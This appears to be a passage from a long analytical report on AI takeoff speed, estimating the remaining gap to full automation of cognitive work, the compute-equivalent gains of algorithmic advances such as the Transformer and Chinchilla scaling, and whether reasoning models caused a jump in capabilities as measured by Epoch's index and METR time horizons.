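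Reaching 20% automation earlier than Davidson expected would not by itself show that the gap to full automation is narrow. Suppose 20% automation took 10^30 effective FLOP instead of 10^32. If all tasks were easier than he thought, full automation might take 10^34, and the gap would still be four orders of magnitude. If only the easy tasks were easier, full automation might still take 10^36, and the gap would be six orders of magnitude.

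### The reviewer's objection

The reviewer of the draft, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, thinks that some of this evidence concerns the wrong distance. The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising flood, with arithmetic long under water and science on the high ground. The reviewer adds that the area of each patch of land should stand for its market value, and its height for how hard the work is for AI compared with people. The gap is then the difference in height between the lowest and the highest land. (Davidson's gap is somewhat smaller, since it starts when a fifth of the land is already under water.)

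The extra compute an AI needs to go from weak to champion play at the board game Go is a poor guide to the remaining gap in automating labour. It can overstate the gap, because only the very best players earn a living from Go, so most of that range of skill has no economic value. It can also understate the gap, because it leaves out how much harder other kinds of work are for AI. AI had already passed the best people in some fields before it reached the level of beginners in others.

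The reviewer thinks IQ is a better guide because it is general and practice does little to raise it. But it gives only a lower limit, because some jobs are unusually hard for machines in addition to demanding more intelligence, and AI has to overcome both difficulties. The reviewer would also cut the brain-size estimate from two orders of magnitude to one, having found some evidence across species that larger brains need more experience, but none within a species.

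When several lower limits differ, the largest one applies. A bridge that must be at least two metres wide for pedestrians and at least five for lorries must be at least five metres wide. The reviewer thinks Davidson was in effect averaging such limits, which would make the bridge three and a half metres wide, and that some of his limits might even add up. If language tasks differ from one another by more than four OOMs, and tasks learned by trial and error carry a further penalty of more than four, the whole range could exceed eight, provided that the tasks at both ends have economic value.

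The logic is sound, but these lower limits are guesses, and the largest of several guesses tends to be too high. If the true lower limit is four OOMs and two people guess two and six, the larger guess is too high by a factor of 100, even though their average is correct. The objection is a good reason to think that four OOMs is too low, and the main reason to think otherwise is the difficulty of automating part of a job. A gap of five or six OOMs seems at least as plausible as four. If the gap is six, a hundredfold improvement would add about 27 percentage points to the share of tasks on the straight line used earlier, instead of 40.

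### What AI's uneven progress suggests

Since 2023, progress has been very uneven, and the time a task takes a person has been a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. On the RLI, success rates do not fall as projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety notes that current models finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but cannot reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. This slightly weakens the argument from long horizons but doesn't refute it, because most RLI projects take hours or days, and the argument is about what a model needs in training.

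New models also improve unevenly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the score on a test with a simulated two-armed robot rose from 27.6% to 64.9%, while the score on a programming test rose from 56.3% to 69.9%. The blogger thezvi finds Fable 5.2 no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The ranking of the leading models also depends on the test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 4.3 points below GPT-6 Astra on the same programming test but 12.5 points above it on a test of business workflows.

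One reading is that a single improvement could automate much of the remaining work. Many projects fail because of one weak step, so a modest gain in reliability could make many of them succeed at once. If a project has ten steps and AI gets each right 83% of the time, it completes about 16% of projects. At 95% per step it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed a legal test more than twice as often as Fable 5.2, far more than its lead on Agents' Last Exam would suggest. Something similar may explain this result, because a single invented citation reduces the score on the legal test to zero.

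The failures may also have a common cause. The Center for AI Safety says its automated judge makes mistakes because it is poor at operating professional software, the same weakness that holds back the AI workers. A method that fixed this would help AI do the work and check it. The robot scores are also evidence that a general improvement can reach distant tasks, since Anthropic says the model improved even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for.

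The remaining tasks may instead need many separate improvements. When Scale Labs examined failed projects from the early agents, 45.6% were of amateurish quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had faulty files and 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed from one view to the next. (Some projects failed in more than one way.) Better checking might catch a missing file, but it would not enable a model to design a good ring. AI has also tended to master tasks one at a time. Hong and colleagues at Epoch dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt, but the model still produced a cluttered graphic when it had to pick up the house style from examples.

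The broadest evidence also favours gradual progress. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of how well AI performed more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found little sign of "crashing waves", or abrupt jumps in narrow sets of tasks. Instead, AI improved continuously across a broad range of work. But they chose tasks that language models could already attempt, so their result is weaker evidence about work that AI can't yet do, where a breakthrough would matter most.

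The case for a single improvement is strongest for digital work in which AI already gets most steps right, though the ten-step example doesn't show how much effective compute it would take to raise reliability from 83% to 99%, a 17-fold cut in errors. The case is much weaker for cognitive work as a whole, because the same method would also have to bring good judgement on open-ended projects, skill with clients and control of physical tasks. A jump from 20% to 60% of tasks therefore seems considerably more plausible than one from 20% to 100%.

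## How much have the largest single improvements in language models been worth?

Even a hundredfold improvement would probably not be enough by itself to finish automating cognitive work. Among the algorithmic changes that researchers have measured in language models, only the Transformer has plausibly produced a gain that large. Estimates of its gain range from about 7-fold to more than 300-fold, depending on the measurement method and the amount of compute.

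### Reading a gain off two curves

To find the compute-equivalent gain of a new method, researchers train models of several sizes with the old method and another set with the new one. They record how much compute each run used and what loss it reached, then fit a curve through the best results for each method, usually of the form

$$L = E + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $C$ is training compute and $E$ is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because the next word of a text can't be fully predicted. The rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows, at a rate set by the exponent $\alpha$. To measure the gain, the researchers pick a loss, find how much compute it takes to reach that loss on each curve, and divide one amount by the other. On a graph with compute on the horizontal axis, the gain appears as the horizontal distance between the curves.

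Using this method, Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4.

A large improvement looks small when measured by the difference in loss at equal compute, which is the vertical distance between the curves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that Transformers have a reducible loss only 4.6% lower than that of older designs of the same size trained on the same amount of text. But loss falls so slowly with compute that the older designs would need about 7.2 times as much compute to match them. The 95% confidence interval for that multiple is wide, from 3.3 to 45.7.

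### The ordinary pace

Whether a gain of 7x or 70x counts as a jump depends on how much algorithms improve in an ordinary year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also provides the best-known estimate of this, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with results on the same few collections of English text. It treats later models as if they had more parameters and training text than they did, and finds the yearly increase that best explains their lower losses. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of about 3x a year. The confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8x to 6.3x.

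Even 3x a year could be too high, because the models with the most compute also tended to have the newest algorithms, which makes their effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might cut the estimated total gain by about a factor of ten. That total was 22,000x over nine years, so the correction would lower the pace from about 3x to 2.4x a year.

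Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability instead of loss, and got a higher number. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. To find out how much the score rises with compute alone, they looked at families of models that a developer had trained with one recipe at several sizes. In their central estimate, the score of the leading models rises by 0.297 points a year beyond what extra compute explains, while a rise of 0.168 points takes $e$ (about 2.7) times as much compute. A year of progress is therefore worth

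$$e^{\,0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The 0.168 figure is the weak point. It comes from twelve models in three Llama families. Using Llama 2 alone gives a pace of 4x a year, while using Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range is 1x to 50x a year. Their central estimate rises to 9x if they follow the models with the most efficient algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models.

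The highest estimate, 16x to 60x a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracks the smallest training run that had reached a given score on an index of ten benchmarks by each date between 2023 and 2025. The median across scores is 16x a year, and a weighted average is about 60x. Results for single scores range from 2x, based on two models released five weeks apart, to 30,000x. A commenter on the paper took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable, and added that developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks. The author expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

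MIRI's number is so high partly because it measures how fast others catch up. Once one laboratory has a capable model, another can train a much smaller one on its answers (distillation) and reach the same score cheaply. Distillation doesn't produce a model better than the leading one, so the estimates of 3x to 9x are more relevant to a jump at the frontier.

Estimates that agree may still be measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that it is a coincidence that three sources all give 3x to 4x a year. One of the three measures the cost of running models, and most of its gain comes from distillation.

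Much of the yearly gain may also come from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets from the same period. The earliest dataset held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The latest draws on the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to select the text that improves models most. Patel and Han write that, on a naive reading, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the same case, but points to signs that changes in architecture and training had begun to contribute more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that some estimates of the pace of progress could change by nearly a factor of ten under different assumptions.

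If better data explains most of the average rate of improvement, then a fast average rate is weak evidence for breakthroughs. Developers improve their data through many separate filters and sources, so the resulting progress is likely to look like a steady trend.

### Which changes account for the gains

Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the total from its parts. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They then retuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

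| Modern component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Adjusts the size of each training step separately for every parameter | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Represents where each token stands in the text | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | Changes the formula inside each layer | 1.17 |
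| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Changes how the learning rate falls during training | Under 1.05 |

None of these is worth even a factor of two, and together they are worth less than the table suggests. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once (all but the optimiser), efficiency fell by 1.33x, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted a fall of 3.55x. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, they measured 7.9x, whereas multiplication predicted 21.7x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what that part contributed. Multiplying the gains that developers report for individual tricks would overstate the total in the same way, so ten improvements of 1.6x each probably do not amount to a hidden hundredfold gain.

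They then trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. An early-style Transformer improved with compute almost as quickly as a modern one, with exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 respectively. An older optimiser also made little difference to the exponent. The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067, so it falls further behind as compute grows. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives the Transformer a gain of about 77-fold over the LSTM. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, the gain is 352-fold.

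The other scale-dependent improvement is Chinchilla scaling, the better split between parameters and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for its gain over the earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues, which gives a factor of about 1 (almost no gain) at 10^19 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. The earlier advice was nearly right for the small models on which Kaplan and colleagues had tested it, but became less accurate as models grew.

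A developer can correct such an error in its next training run without inventing anything, so Chinchilla scaling is in principle a good example of a sudden improvement. But only a developer who had kept following the old advice up to 10^24 FLOP would have seen the gain of 18, and Gundlach and colleagues note that nobody knows which recipe many developers were using. A similar jump could happen again only if the leading laboratories were all making a large mistake that none of them had noticed.

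Smaller changes contribute a factor of 2.6 in this reconstruction. Most of that comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. They count for a factor of 2. Multiplying everything gives

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400$$

or 3,360 before rounding. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. On that basis the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total and Chinchilla scaling for 16%, so two changes produced 88% of the progress. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 from the statistical estimate. Better data, which the reconstruction leaves out, might explain much of the difference.

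The 88% depends on a long extrapolation, from experiments at around 10^17 FLOP to training runs 100,000 times larger. If the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total falls to 485 or rises to 35,860. The two changes still account for most of the total in either case. Researchers may also have tuned LSTMs less carefully than Transformers, which would make the measured difference too large.

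If the finding is roughly right, part of the measured 3x a year may come from one 2017 discovery, the Transformer, whose advantage increased as compute budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time and no other changes. The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. Algorithms can therefore appear to improve exponentially without any new discoveries.

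### Do other estimates agree?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* also finds that the largest improvements depend on scale, using a more direct measure of the Transformer's value when it was new. In the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the smaller of two versions used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match or beat a translation system that had used 7.7 × 10^19, about 23 times as much. The larger version used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to perform about as well as a group of combined models that had used 1.2 × 10^21, about 52 times as much. These comparisons need no extrapolation because they involve real systems at the scale of the time, but they cover only translation, and different teams had built and tuned the systems.

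For mixture-of-experts models, the same source gives a 7- to 11-fold gain, while Gundlach and colleagues settle on 2-fold. The 11-fold figure comes from comparing two finished models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 2.8 million hours of chip time to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million and performed similarly or worse. The two also differ in their data, chips and many other methods, so the gap can't all be due to mixture-of-experts. The 2-fold estimate is the better guide because it rests mostly on comparisons at equal compute.

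*Rethinking LLM Advancement* also reports experiments on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention and multi-query attention, two memory-saving changes to how the model relates tokens to one another, made the smaller model less efficient, with gains of 0.52 and 0.67, where 1 is break-even. In the larger model the gains were 0.96 and 0.93, which fits the idea that some improvements only help at scale. However, the larger models with these changes ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which should have meant a gain above 1, so there seems to be an error in the calculation. Three improvements that were supposed to work equally well at any scale fell from a combined 3.5x in the smaller model to 1.8x in the larger one. Two model sizes are too few to show whether any of these differences reflect a trend or chance.

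Henry Josephson, who worked on those experiments, goes further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025). He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to improvements that need large amounts of compute, and nearly all of those he could find were the Transformer and its derivatives. He quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as saying that laboratories often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and "every once in a while very large ones (~10x)". Amodei has seen results that his company doesn't publish, so his description is useful evidence that large unpublished improvements exist. It also suggests that a 100x gain would be unusual even inside a leading laboratory.

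All these numbers concern the first stage of training. They leave out reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering.

### Why the Transformer's lead grows

The clearest illustration of scale dependence comes from speech. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and Transformers on up to 23,000 hours of voice commands and queries from people's homes. The models predicted the next moments of a recording from the sound that came before. As compute grew, both designs approached the same irreducible loss, with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer. Halving the loss above that level took 63.5 times as much compute for the LSTM, but only 33.7 times as much for the Transformer. Each halving therefore multiplied the Transformer's compute advantage by 63.5/33.7, or about 1.9.

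The LSTM did better in small models. According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the two curves cross at about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Call that amount $C_0$. A Transformer trained with compute $C$ then has the same loss as an LSTM trained with compute $C_{\text{LSTM}}$ when

$$\left(\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_0}\right)^{0.167} = \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{0.197}$$

Raising both sides to the power 1/0.167 turns the exponent on the right into 0.197/0.167, which is 1.18. Dividing by $C/C_0$ leaves the gain:

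$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C} = \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{0.18}$$

| Compute used to train the Transformer | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP | 1 |
| 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP | 1.4 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 2.8 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 33 |

The lead grows by a factor of about 1.5 with every tenfold increase in compute. The same algebra with the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured on text (0.093 and 0.067) gives a lead proportional to compute to the power of 0.39, which is a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase.

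That difference shows that extending such curves is risky. Over ten orders of magnitude, a power of 0.18 multiplies the lead by 63, while a power of 0.39 multiplies it by more than 7,000. Small errors within one experiment can also change the estimate substantially. If the LSTM's exponent in the speech experiments were 0.177 instead of 0.167, and the curves still crossed at the same point, the gain at 10^27 FLOP would be 9. With an exponent of 0.157, it would be 143.

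The speech formula also doesn't fit other data. It gives a gain of 1.4 at 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, the compute used for the larger Transformer of 2017, but on translation that model was already ahead by a factor of about 50. Droppo and Elibol's data covered only about two orders of magnitude in model size and amount of speech, and nobody has trained an LSTM with anything like 10^24 FLOP. It's reasonable to conclude that the Transformer's lead grew with scale, but any figure for its lead in the largest models is close to a guess.

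### A breakthrough found when compute is already vast

Training runs were small when the Transformer appeared, so developers at first got only a small part of its eventual benefit. The rest came over several years, as larger compute budgets increased the gain. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the Transformer's lead grew from 77x to 352x between 2017 and 2023. A compute budget growing 4.1x a year, their figure for notable models, would have grown almost 5,000-fold over the same six years. The trend looked fairly smooth partly because a single discovery kept producing gains.

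A laboratory that found an equally scale-dependent method today could use it at large scale immediately. Suppose the speech formula held exactly and developers had kept using LSTMs until their training runs reached 10^27 FLOP. The first large Transformer would then have been worth a factor of 33 at once, compared with 1.4 for one the size of the larger 2017 model. This is probably the best argument that the next breakthrough could be more sudden than past ones. Most of the record so far comes from a period when compute was scarce, so it may understate the effect of one discovery when compute is plentiful.

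The same property makes such a method harder to find. Researchers usually try an idea on a small model first, and the Transformer would have looked like a step backwards below the crossing point in the speech experiments. A laboratory can't do a full-sized training run for every idea that fails in a small test. Josephson concludes that a software feedback loop without more chips would be difficult, because the most valuable improvements need a lot of compute to develop and confirm.

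Josephson reports that Davidson disagrees, because researchers can run a new method at several small sizes and extrapolate, and because algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer laboratories can now afford runs at the frontier. Josephson accepts part of this but replies that "small" experiments have grown. One that uses hundreds of leading chips is small next to a full training run, but it would have been enormous a few years earlier and may be large enough to reveal a better exponent.

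If Josephson is right about these mid-sized experiments, they make discovery easier but also make a surprise less likely. Laboratories with a lot of compute have been able to look for scale-dependent methods for years, and would have had a good chance of noticing any that work at moderate scale. Any methods still to be found are more likely to be ones that work only in very large runs, or that nobody has thought of. A laboratory would also see the first signs in its own experiments before committing to a full training run, so a jump might surprise the laboratory less than the public.

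### From factors to tasks and years

Estimates of the improvement from the Transformer range from 7x to 77x, excluding the extrapolation to 2023. On the straight line, an improvement of that size would take AI from 20% of tasks to between 37% and 58% if the gap is four orders of magnitude, or to between 31% and 45% if it is six. Even the extrapolated 352x would only take AI to 71% with the smaller gap or 54% with the larger one. No measured improvement in the training of language models comes near the 10,000x that could by itself close a gap of four orders of magnitude. But the record covers only about a decade of work and one clear breakthrough, so it can't rule out a larger one.

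To turn a gain $G$ into years of ordinary progress, divide its logarithm by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor $r$:

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log G}{\log r}$$

A 60x gain is worth 3.7 years of progress if algorithms improve by 3x a year and nothing else changes. But capabilities also rise because developers spend more on compute. If training compute grows by 5x a year, effective compute grows by 15x a year and the same gain is worth 1.5 years.

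| Gain | Algorithms alone, 3x a year | With compute growing 5x a year | With algorithms at 6x and compute at 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 (Chinchilla scaling in 2023) | 1.2 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |
| 7.2 (Transformer, statistical estimate) | 1.8 years | 0.7 years | 0.6 years |
| 60 | 3.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 352 (Transformer in 2023, extrapolated) | 5.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
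| 10,000 | 8.4 years | 3.4 years | 2.7 years |

The columns that include compute are the right ones for judging a jump in capabilities, because a breakthrough has to be large compared with progress from all sources. None of the gains in the table reaches the ten-year standard that AI Impacts uses. If only algorithms improve, at 3x a year, a ten-year jump would require a gain of about 59,000x. If compute grows too, it would require a gain of almost twelve orders of magnitude. On most estimates, that is far more than the gap between 20% and full automation.

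The trend gives only weak evidence that the Transformer caused a jump. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compares the pace of progress before and after several cutoff years. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, but the difference was slight when the cutoff was a year earlier or later. The data are too noisy to rule out a moderate change.

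Converting gains into years does make breakthroughs look smaller than they are. The average of 3x a year already includes the Transformer, so the Transformer is partly being compared with itself. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, everything other than the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling adds up to 2.6x over eleven years, or about 9% a year. At that rate, a 77x gain would equal 50 years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The true rate was faster, because the 2.6x leaves out better data. But even at 9% a year, the gain would equal only about three years of progress once compute growth of 4.1x a year is included. For a breakthrough of this size to be worth much more than that, spending on compute would first have to grow more slowly.

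## Was the arrival of reasoning models such a jump?

The most recent candidate for a breakthrough is the reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. By December, reasoning models had put the best AI roughly one to four years ahead of the earlier trend, and capabilities have risen faster since.

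The reviewer of Davidson's draft thought that a trick like chain of thought might be enough for AI to automate the rest of human labour within a few years. Reasoning models are a fair test of that idea because they are trained to use chain of thought. Almost two years after o1's preview, Claude Fable 5 still failed about five in six of the freelance projects on the RLI.

### How the method works

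A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it produces. If it has to answer a hard question immediately, it can only use a few tokens' worth. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation and lets it build on results it has already written. In 2022, researchers at Google found that large models solved many more arithmetic problems if the prompt included examples with the steps written out.

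Prompting only draws on what a model learned from ordinary text. Reasoning models get further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5. The model writes sixteen solutions, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one, which is 1, so nobody has to write a worked solution or read the attempts. If four are right, training makes the tokens in those four solutions more likely and the tokens in the other twelve less likely. Over many problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a calculation or abandoning a bad approach, become more common.

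The method works best where a program can check the answer. Mathematics problems have known solutions, and a computer can run tests on code, but no comparable test exists for a short story or a marketing plan.

Thinking for longer also costs more each time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model with an optional thinking mode, wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with the mode on.

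The preview of o1 was much better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, at problems of this kind. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, it scored in the 62nd percentile of human competitors, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*. Rivals soon released their own reasoning models, with DeepSeek and Google doing so in January 2025 and Anthropic following with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. By October, every major general-purpose model went through this kind of training, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

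### The gain in compute

Epoch AI expressed the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. It fitted a curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pre-training compute (the compute for the first stage of training, on text). It used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match o1, then divided that by the amount GPT-4o had used. The gain was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute, so nearly all of the gain came from the method.

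Epoch AI repeated this with other pairs of models and two sets of mathematics problems, MATH level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x, which is similar to the lower estimates for the Transformer. On the straight line used earlier, a 10x gain would take AI from 20% of cognitive tasks to 40% if the gap is four orders of magnitude and the gain applies equally to every kind of work.

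Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without its thinking mode, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the training from the effect of thinking for longer. Epoch AI found that the two contributed about equally. Since the effects multiply, a total gain of 10x would mean about 3.2x from each. This is close to Davidson's illustration, in which 100 times as much thinking has the same effect as a training run 10 times larger. At that rate, 10 to 20 times as many tokens should have the same effect as a training run 3.2 to 4.5 times larger.

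These estimates are rough. Developers don't reveal which ordinary model each reasoning model started from, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning training. The fitted curve also includes improvements from better algorithms in the effect of compute, so it probably understates how much extra compute GPT-4o would have needed. Some models may have seen the test questions in training, which could make the estimates too high.

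The gain was much larger in mathematics than in some other kinds of task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on the mock AIME as on the science questions. Reasoning models barely improved on the existing trend in a test of creative fiction or in GeoBench, in which the model guesses a photograph's location. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing.

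One explanation is that fiction is hard to mark automatically and that GeoBench depends on understanding images. But reasoning models did better on VPCT, which also uses images, and on AidanBench, which tests creative answers to open-ended questions. Only about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement. That makes the advance broader than many earlier refinements, although benchmarks tend to consist of self-contained tasks with clear answers, which reasoning models are best at.

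### The jump on a single scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability $C$ has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

on a benchmark of difficulty $D$. The slope $\alpha$ determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the marks. By fitting all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, Epoch AI can compare models that took different tests. The units are arbitrary, so it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

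Epoch AI gives the following scores for the leading models before and after o1, using data from September 2026. (It has since changed the statistical method behind the index.)

| Release date | Model | Reasoning model? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 130.0 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | Yes | 135.8 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | Yes | 136.6 |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | No | 134.3 |
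| 11 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 135.2 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | Yes | 142.7 |

The best score rose by 6.6 points in the twelve weeks to September and by 12.7 points in the six months to December. The discontinuity, in years, is the rise divided by the earlier yearly rate, minus the time that passed.

The answer depends heavily on how fast scores were rising before reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024. The best score rose by 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4, in March 2023, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3.0 points a year. A line through the leading non-reasoning models up to February 2025 rises by 6 points a year, though some of these models came out after o1.

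| Earlier rate | September rise, in years of progress | December rise, in years of progress | Discontinuity by December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 years |
| 6 points a year | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 years |
| 3.0 points a year | 2.2 | 4.2 | 3.7 years |

The lowest rate is the least reliable. It starts at GPT-4, which was a large advance, so it measures a period of slow progress just afterwards. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, so the early rate could be anywhere from zero to about 7 points a year. The rate of 8 covers a longer period, but it relies on scores from before 2023 that Epoch AI warns are very uncertain.

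Two other calculations suggest that the smaller estimates are more accurate. Epoch AI fits separate lines to the leading reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the day of o1's preview, the lines were 4.7 points apart, which is about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning line's pace. The compute-equivalent gain gives a similar result. If effective compute was growing 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a tenfold gain equalled about ten months of progress.

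Part of the December rise would also have happened without o1. By then, Gemini 2.0 Flash had raised the best score among non-reasoning models to 135.2, so o1 led them by 7.5 points, or a little under a year of progress at 8 points a year.

All of this assumes a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says it should in theory, but other quantities people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the statistical model determines the size of the intervals. If a point between 130 and 143 represented half as much capability as a point between 126 and 130, the largest estimate in the table would fall from 4.2 years of progress to 2.1. The index is therefore better evidence that a jump occurred than of its size.

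### A steeper trend

After o1, the best score also began to rise faster. The line through the leading reasoning models climbs 14 points a year, more than twice as fast as the line for non-reasoning models. It remained a good fit up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

A jump alone would keep the new trend line a fixed distance above the old one, while a steeper slope makes the gap grow over time. By June 2026, the line for reasoning models was about 18 points above where the older line would have been. About a quarter of that gap came from the initial jump and the rest from the steeper slope. The whole gap is equivalent to about three years of progress at the old rate, assuming that ordinary models would have kept improving at the same pace.

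Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this pattern was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. It fitted each curve only to earlier data, then checked how well the curve predicted the following six months. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models showing both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data can't establish that there was a sharp break.

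Those three measures rely mostly on mathematics and programming. The fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

### METR's time horizons

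One of the three accelerating measures comes from METR, an organisation that tests how much AI can do on its own. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert would take. The AI is usually much faster. METR gives each model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks.

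| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The trend gets steeper with both sets of tasks, but its pace depends on the tasks used. Since 2024, horizons have grown about 10x a year on the original set and 17x on the new one. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

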